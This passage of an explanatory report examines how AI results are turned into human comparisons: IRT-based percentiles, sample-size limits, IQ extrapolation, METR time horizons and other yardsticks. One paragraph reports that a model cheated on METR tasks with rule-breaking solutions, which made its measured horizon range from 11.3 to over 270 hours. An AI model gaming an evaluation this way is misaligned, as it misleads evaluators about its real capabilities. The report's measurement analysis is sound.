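3. Solving for the difficulty gives b = z × √(1 + σ²), where z is the value that a share p of a normal distribution exceeds. For p = 10%, z is 1.28.
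4. A system that solves half of such items has an ability equal to b, so it outperforms a share Φ(b) of people.

If ability alone decides success, σ is 0, b is 1.28 and the system is at the 90th percentile. For a logistic model with discrimination a, σ is about 1.702/a, a standard conversion that *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT* (Cho, 2023) examines. If a is 2, σ is 0.85, b is 1.28 × 1.31 = 1.68, and the system is at the 95th percentile. If a is 1, σ is 1.70, b is 1.28 × 1.97 = 2.53, and the system is at the 99.4th percentile.

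| Share of people who solve the items | Percentile if ability alone decides | Discrimination of 2 | Discrimination of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10th | 5th | 0.6th |
| 50% | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| 25% | 75th | 81st | 91st |
| 10% | 90th | 95th | 99.4th |
| 1% | 99th | 99.9th | 99.9998th |

The percentiles move away from the middle because weaker test-takers account for many of the correct answers on hard items. With a discrimination of 1, a person of average ability solves about 7% of the items that 10% of people solve, and someone at the 90th percentile solves only 22%, so very few people solve half of them. The same effect lowers the percentile of a system that fails half of the easy items. At the same discrimination, almost everyone solves more than half of the items that 90% of people solve.

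Discriminations of 1 and 2 are both ordinary. *Psychometric evaluation of a national exam for clinical undergraduates* gives 0.8 to 2.5 as the range for good items, which would put the system anywhere from the 94th percentile to the 99.9th. The formula also contains a constant that some researchers set to 1 and others to 1.7. The table assumes 1. If a report gives a discrimination of 2 but uses 1.7, the system is at the 92nd percentile instead of the 95th, so a reported discrimination is of little use without the formula.

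The bottom right figure in the table is the least trustworthy. It means about one person in 460,000 would match the system. Using the logistic curve instead of its normal approximation changes that to about one in five million, although the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

Including people who can't answer any item has much less effect. If they make up a fifth of the population, 12.5% of the rest solve an item that 10% of everyone solves. Repeating the calculation for the rest and adding the fifth back puts the system at the 94.8th percentile instead of the 95.4th, or the 99.1st instead of the 99.4th.

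Specialised knowledge causes a larger error. Under the model, people differ in a single ability, but a chemist and a historian may each solve the hard items in their own subject and no others. Suppose ten equally common kinds of specialist each solve a different tenth of the items, and nobody else solves any. Every item then has the same success rate, but no one solves more than a tenth of the test. A language model that solves half of the test would outperform everybody, even though its percentile within any one subject could be modest.

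Researchers could estimate item discriminations for part of the world scale, because ICAR provides individual answers and TIMSS publishes its own estimates. Romero and colleagues distinguish an item's success rate from its IRT difficulty, but they estimate only the success rate. Their levels therefore support statements such as "this system solves half of the items that about 10% of people solve", but a percentile would also require estimates of the items' IRT parameters.

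### Counting the people a system outscores

The direct method, which avoids the conversion, is to give the same test to the system and to a sample of people, then count how many people score lower. Google DeepMind proposes this for its ten faculties. If the system outscores 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen people, it is at the 90th percentile, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If it outscores 27 of 30, the estimate is the same, but the 95% interval runs from about the 74th to the 97th percentile.

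This count doesn't require a normal distribution or an estimate of discrimination, but each person must answer enough items for a meaningful total, which is impractical for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Gignac and Ilić address this problem in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) by using standard item-selection methods to shorten AI benchmarks to about 60 questions, with reliabilities of 0.959 to 0.989. Reliability is the share of score variation that comes from real differences between test-takers, so a value of 1 would mean no measurement error.

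Even with these reliabilities, a percentile rank is somewhat uncertain. At a reliability of 0.959, the standard error of a score is a fifth of the standard deviation, so a result at the 90th percentile has a 95% range from about the 81st to the 95th. At 0.989, the range is the 86th to the 93rd. Both reliabilities come from tests of AI models, and reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. If people differ less than the models did, the same 60 questions would rank them less precisely.

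The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a direct comparison between an AI system and human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025), an experimental OpenAI model worked on the six problems under competition rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools. It solved five and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı* (2025) reports that 67 of the more than 600 contestants won gold. Everyone without a gold medal scored lower than the model, so it was at about the 90th percentile of contestants or above.

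That percentile is relative to contestants whom their countries had picked as their best young mathematicians. Among teenagers in general, the rank would be far higher, but nobody can calculate it from the contest because ordinary teenagers don't take part. Converting one percentile to the other would require linking the olympiad to a test that the public takes, and such a link is weak when almost everyone in the public would score zero on the olympiad.

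### How many people a rare ability requires

When nobody in a sample solves an item, its true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, a random sample of n people contains no solver with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

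About half of the items on the world scale come from ReliabilityBench, which 189 people answered. Even if they had been a random sample and had all tried every item, an item that nobody solved would show only that the success rate is probably below 3/189, or 1.6%. An item that one person in 1,000 can solve is four levels away on the base-10 scale from one that one in ten million can solve, but most likely nobody in the sample would solve either.

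Much larger samples also give imprecise estimates at the highest levels. If one person in 100,000 can solve an item, a random sample of 100,000 contains no solvers 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. A researcher could easily report a rate of zero or twice the true rate. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value takes about 25 solvers, which means testing about 2.5 million people.

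Bias in who volunteers can make the upper bound safer. If able people are more likely to volunteer and none of the volunteers succeeds, the success rate in the whole population is probably even lower than the rule suggests. But the bound only limits the rate from above, so we can't use it to tell which of two unsolved items is harder.

Testing specialists may be cheaper, but using their results to estimate the population's success rate requires assuming that practically nobody else can solve the problem. Suppose that 1% of a population has a mathematics degree and that ten of 1,000 randomly chosen graduates solve a problem. Graduates who can solve it then make up about 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, of the population. Even if nobody in a sample of 1,000 non-graduates solves it, the true success rate among non-graduates could be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would add about 30 times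 as many solvers. The assumption may be reasonable for graduate-level mathematics, but it is much riskier for a logic puzzle.

The rule of three also limits what the direct method can show. A system that outscores every person in a random sample of 189 is probably above the 98.4th percentile, and one that outscores all of 1,000 people is probably above the 99.7th. To support a claim of the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, a system would have to outscore everyone in a sample of about 300, or all but one person in a sample of about 470. Burnell and colleagues, who use the 99th percentile as their highest benchmark, warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

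### What IQ tests assume about the upper tail

IQ tests report scores that are rarer than any in their norm samples, the groups of people whose results set the scale. The publisher ranks the sample's raw scores and gives each rank the value it would have in a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 97.7% of the sample gets an IQ of 130. Few or no people in the sample get each of the highest raw scores, so the publisher has to smooth the trend between raw scores and IQs and extend it upwards.

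An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, about one person in 31,600 scores at least that high, so a norm sample of 2,000 people has only a 6% chance of including such a person. Assigning a score of 160 therefore requires assuming that the normal shape continues beyond the sample, that the hardest items still measure the same ability, and that each further correct answer raises the score by as much as the trend at lower scores suggests.

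The first assumption is especially hard to check. Cho compares the normal curve with a logistic curve scaled to match it. The two stay within about one percentage point of each other, so a sample of 2,000 people could hardly distinguish them. But the normal curve puts 0.1% of people more than three standard deviations below the average, while the logistic curve puts 0.6% there. Both curves are symmetric, so the same is true above the average, and the ratio between them grows further out. At four standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 160, the logistic curve gives about one person in 900 and the normal curve one in 31,600, a difference of a factor of 35.

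Some abilities do not follow a normal distribution at the extremes. If people could repeat seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a normal distribution would predict that only about eight people alive could repeat 16 or more. Competitors in memory contests can repeat hundreds because they learn techniques that most people never try, and a norm sample of untrained people would give no evidence that such scores are possible.

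For an AI system, the extrapolation can become meaningless. In the same example, a model that repeated 300 digits would be 195 standard deviations above average. A normal distribution assigns a percentile to that score, but the percentile comes from the formula and doesn't describe any real group of people. Reporting the model's actual limit, 300 digits, is more useful. If an extrapolated rank is still worth reporting, the report should show where the human data end.

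### Problems that nobody has solved

A scale based on human success stops at the best human. With 8.2 billion people alive, the smallest success rate above zero is one in 8.2 billion, which the formula with √10 places at level 10.4. A problem that no one has solved has no level, so the scale cannot distinguish a problem just beyond the best living mathematician from one far beyond.

AI systems now solve such problems. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, a result the company released in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus intensely but only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019 (IT之家, *OpenAI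 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 2026). The new proof uses an auxiliary equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had a computer-checkable version on 19 October.

The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a thin needle. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians had proved the conjecture only up to three dimensions. A percentile would add nothing to these facts, because the system did something no person had done, and a second system that proved a much harder theorem would be in the same place on the human scale.

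Solving an open problem also does not put a system above everyone in mathematics as a whole. Unlike test questions, research problems aren't drawn from a fixed set before the work starts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry that had been open since 1946. The company had evaluated the model on a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and this was one that it solved. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the model attempted.

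Researchers could extend the scale upwards by ranking unsolved problems according to how many AI systems solve them. The upper part would then shift when new models arrive, as any scale fitted to AI models does. Reporting the human-anchored and model-based parts separately would at least keep the lower levels stable.

### Repeated runs, prompts and tools

Error in the AI system's result also affects its percentile. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating the same task can produce "wildly different results", particularly when the task has many steps. Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 items that 10% of people solve. Its success rate on other items of this kind could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. That range corresponds to the 93rd to 97th percentile if discrimination is set at 2, and to the 98.3rd to 99.8th if it is set at 1. The choice of discrimination therefore matters at least as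 much as the error from using only 100 items.

Running the system again on the same items shows how much its answers vary, but not whether the items are typical. A system that always solves the same 50 of 100 items would score 50% every time but might score 40% on a new set. More runs reduce the error from varying answers, but reducing the error from the choice of items requires more items.

The rule for combining runs can matter more than either. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each item on each run, and the researchers count an item as solved if any of five independent runs succeeds. The success rate rises to 97%, and with a discrimination of 2, the percentile rises from the 95th to the 99.97th. People who took the test had one attempt, so the higher figure compares the system's best of five tries with a person's only try. That figure may still be relevant to a user who can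 easily check answers, such as a programmer with automatic tests, but it isn't the system's rank among people taking an exam.

Choosing the best prompt has a milder effect of the same kind. If 11 versions of the instructions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score will be nearly five points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the scores from all versions, or by choosing one version on separate items before the test.

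Tools and computing power make it unclear what counts as one test-taker. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with the abilities of its tools is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The boundary is even less clear for teams of AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

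A fair human comparison for 10,000 agents is hard to choose. Under the 95% rule that defines the levels, a random group of 10,000 people has a 95% chance of including someone who can solve a level 4 item, though hardly anyone in it could do so alone. Comparing the whole team of agents with one person would give the system credit for its numbers, but a comparison with 10,000 strangers would ignore the agents' ability to share their work. A report can leave this choice to the reader if it states the number of agents, the cost and the time.

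### Why separate percentiles do not combine

Averaging a system's percentiles in several abilities doesn't give its overall percentile. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile in each of ten abilities, and people's scores in every pair of abilities have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the system's average score is at about the 96th percentile of people's averages, because most people who are strong in some abilities are weaker in others. Only about one person in 600 would equal or beat the system in all ten abilities.

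These figures depend on how strongly the ten abilities are correlated. If the abilities were unrelated, the system's average would be at the 99.997th percentile, and only one person in ten billion would match it in all ten. If they were perfectly correlated, all three figures would be the 90th percentile or its equivalent, one person in ten.

An average can also hide the most important differences between scores. A model at the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension and the 1st in interpreting pictures averages 50, but its abilities are very different from those of a person who is average at both. The low score matters if the model will be reading engineering drawings, but not if it will only be summarising contracts.

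Researchers can calculate a valid overall percentile if the same people take all the tests. They choose a weight for each ability, compute each person's weighted total, and find the percentage of people whose totals are below the system's. Different weights may give a different percentile. Researchers can't use this method with the five sources behind the world scale because those sources tested different people. They can't tell from the data, for example, how a teenager's PISA mathematics score relates to the same teenager's ICAR reasoning score. Until one sample takes a full set of tests, researchers can defend only a list of separate percentiles.

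### Stating a result

The claim "System X reasons better than 95% of humans" leaves out nearly everything needed to check it. The table gives a complete version of this claim for an imaginary system. Beside it, the table restates in the same form the claim that OpenAI's 2025 model was at "gold-medal level" in mathematics.

| Part of the statement | "System X reasons better than 95% of humans" | "Gold-medal level" in mathematics |
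|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in one country, from a random sample of 1,000 | More than 600 olympiad contestants chosen by their countries |
| Items | 100 unpublished logic questions in text, each solved by about 10% of the people who tried it | The six problems of the 2025 olympiad |
| Conditions | Same instructions and time limit for people and system; no tools; one attempt per item; mean of 20 runs | Two sessions of four and a half hours; no internet or tools; three former medallists as graders; computing cost undisclosed |
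| Method | Conversion with an IRT model, because each person answered only 20 of the items; discrimination of 2, estimated from their answers | Direct comparison of total scores |
| Result and interval | 50% of items solved; 95th percentile, with a 95% interval from the 93rd to the 97th, not counting error in the discrimination | 35 of 42 points; about the 90th percentile or above; no interval published |
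| Extrapolated part | The normal distribution of ability; no claim about other countries or the world | None among contestants; no claim about the public or about other kinds of mathematics |

The olympiad result needs no statistical model, but six problems leave much uncertainty. Solving five of six is compatible with a true success rate on similar problems from 36% to over 99%. The imaginary system's result is more precise but covers a much narrower skill. A reader who doubts the discrimination of 2 can substitute another value and recalculate the percentile.

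## When another human yardstick serves better

A percentile ranks an AI system among people, but someone planning a project may care more about how much of the work the system could do. Other yardsticks compare AI results with the time people need for a task, the average score of a group such as PhD scientists, the judgement of experts, or a checklist of human abilities. None of them requires estimating how billions of untested people would do, which is the weakest step in building a world scale.

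### Human working time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it would complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The calculation resembles the one for an ADeLe ability score, with human time in place of a rated level. METR runs the system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a logistic curve to its success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

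The people METR timed are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are new to each project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, not to a colleague who already knows the code. METR thinks they probably took longer than an expert would in everyday work.

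A time horizon can't be converted into a percentile, because METR uses one typical time for each task rather than the spread of times across people. Long tasks also aren't necessarily ones that few people can do. Most literate adults could proofread a long book, but nearly everyone may fail a five-minute logic puzzle.

For most tasks, METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. If one contractor finishes in two hours and three others give up after six, the task counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.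 If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the growth rate stays the same. But if the strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it was.

The 2026 figures are imprecise because the best systems have nearly reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. METR now labels any result above 16 hours unreliable.

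Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated solutions that broke the rules. According to R&D World, counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Stronger models have appeared since, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

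Equal steps on the time scale don't represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

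### Benchmark hours and working hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledges much of the criticism about realism. A computer can score every task, none involves working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

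OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

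Some of this gap comes from how the human times were obtained. OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take and did not time anyone. If its estimates were for its own researchers, who know the code, a task it rates at one hour might take one of METR's contractors several hours. Naam mentions estimates that familiarity can make an expert up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than a benchmark.

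### Estimating human time from AI results

Timing professionals is expensive, and each new benchmark needs new timings. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid this by estimating human times from AI models' results. They fit a two-parameter IRT model to the successes and failures of many AI models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. This gives every task a difficulty b, but on a scale with no natural unit. They then use the 170 METR tasks with known human times, h, to fit a straight line:

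log h = slope × b + intercept

Each unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If one task takes people ten minutes, a task three units harder should take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes. The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), which still leaves large errors for single tasks. If the times had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the typical error would be a factor of 2.7.

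Liu and colleagues tested the line on Cybench, a set of competition cybersecurity challenges, where the human time is how long it took until somebody first solved the challenge. They excluded challenges that no model had solved. For the rest, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the true time, but R² was only 0.45. Both figures can be right only if the few estimates outside that range were very far off or the challenges had similar solve times. If the solve times were similar, guessing the same middling time for every challenge would have put about four fifths of the guesses between half and double the true time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the estimates rose with the human time categories and fitted them better than estimates by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did.

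Liu and colleagues also find that the length of the tasks that the best models can solve, measured in human time, doubles about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, since they use METR's own tasks and times to convert difficulty into hours. If Fithian's curve is right, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the method can't reliably use AI results to work out which of them take people longer. It also can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that no model solves, so it is weakest at the limits of what AI can do.

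### Groups of people entered as models

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses AI results. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, even when models have no benchmarks in common. A score of 2.54 means little to most readers, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the closely related "Rosetta Stone" method, which Epoch AI developed with Google DeepMind researchers. The lab collected published human results on the same benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and entered each group as if it were another AI model.

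| Group | Capability score | Human results listed | Comparison with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 | Passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | Above GPT-5 (2.81), the strongest model included |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | Forecast to be passed in October 2027 |

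The placements rest on very little data. The "top performer" group has two results, the best player's score on GeoBench and one three-time olympiad gold medallist's score on a set of mathematics problems. The "domain expert" group has three, two competing GPQA Diamond baselines of 81.2% and 69.7% and an estimate from the MMLU paper. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The filter used to select the questions lowered this score, so the group's placement is probably too low.

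The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab itself doubts that one scale can measure both people and AI. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but an AI model may not be able to. The analysts therefore removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, and limited their conclusions to technical and scientific skills. With all 38 included, the average human scored above the domain experts. The average humans had taken many of the common-sense tests, which the method rates as very difficult because AI models used to fail them. The experts had mostly taken science tests. When the analysts filled in some of the missing scores with invented but plausible ones, most expert groups moved back above the average human, whose score still looked too high.

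Removing the benchmarks on which people and AI differ most makes the remaining ones fit a single axis better, but it also removes much of the evidence against that axis. The placements do support the narrower claim that by 2025 models had passed the average score of PhD-level experts on certain closed-ended science tests. They don't provide percentiles, because only an average is available for each group.

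### Expert judgement and a checklist of abilities

The AI Capability Indicators (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five described levels, and the fifth stands for full human ability. Experts weigh the available evidence and judge which level current AI systems reach. This lets the OECD cover abilities such as social interaction, for which good tests are scarce, and government officials can easily understand the descriptions. But two panels of experts could weigh the same evidence differently. The levels are also criterion-referenced, so they don't show what share of people would reach them.

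*A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a well-educated adult, using a checklist taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones, and draws on about a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. The checklist covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
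|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of available points it earned, not its percentile among people. To find its percentile, testers would have to give the whole checklist to a sample of adults. GPT-5 would rank below all of them if they scored between 85% and 98%, but it could rank near the middle if many scored under 50%. An adult who knows no history loses two points under general knowledge, so even well-educated people may fall short of 100%.

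The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared 80, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. The ten separate results are more useful than the total because they show that GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

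### One number or a profile

The ADeLe paper criticises single-number measures for hiding such differences, since a total neither explains a failure nor predicts results on a new kind of task. Measuring tasks by the time humans need has the same weakness. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone could not show which tasks fell into which group. A demand profile might help identify them if the tasks GPT-5 always failed shared some requirement.

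Those who favor a single number reply that it is easier to track over time. Each of the eighteen abilities has its own trend, and a system can improve in some but not in others. A government that wants to set a threshold, or a forecaster who wants to know whether progress is speeding up, needs a way to combine them. METR's horizons serve this purpose fairly well, since their doubling time hardly changes when analysts correct the human times. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the horizons differ greatly between them. A single trend is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what a given system can do today.

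### One decision under each yardstick

Suppose a company employs an engineer to write the software that runs its AI models for customers, and it wants to know whether an AI agent could do this engineer's work.

| Yardstick | What it requires | What it would tell the company | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-population scale | Human success rates on rated items, extrapolated to everyone | Whether the agent fails at things that most people can do | How the agent compares with engineers |
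| METR's time horizon | Timed professionals and automatically scored tasks | How long a self-contained software task the agent can usually finish | How it copes with the company's own code and unclear requests |
| BRIDGE | Many models' results on the company's tasks, plus METR's timings | Roughly how long each task would take a contractor | How long the tasks that no model solves would take |
| Epoch index with human groups | Published human averages on the same benchmarks | Whether the agent beats PhD-level experts on science questions | Nearly everything about engineering |
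| OECD indicators | A panel of experts | Whether a broad ability is far below the human level | Whether the agent can do any particular task |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A tester who works through the checklist | Whether a basic ability, such as remembering last week's work, is missing | Specialist skill, which the checklist leaves out on purpose |

METR's horizon is the most relevant of these because it comes from similar work, but the company would have to discount it heavily. BRIDGE would add little because the company would first have to run AI models on its own tasks, which would already show which tasks the models can solve. Google DeepMind's protocol could produce a relevant percentile if the human sample consisted of working engineers instead of educated adults in general, though recruiting and testing them would be expensive.

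A trial on the company's own work would be more informative than any of the yardsticks, as long as it measured each kind of work separately. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models. An engineer whose tasks were 20% monitoring, 30% launching and 50% coding could expect the agent to complete about 39% of them. If the shares of monitoring and coding were swapped, the figure would be 55%.

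The company also has to count the time spent checking the agent's work. If a coding task takes the engineer three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, a 25% success rate saves an average of 0.25 × 180 − 20 = 25 minutes per task. That is a reason to give the engineer the agent, but not to replace the engineer. Below an 11% success rate, checking would take more time than the agent saved.
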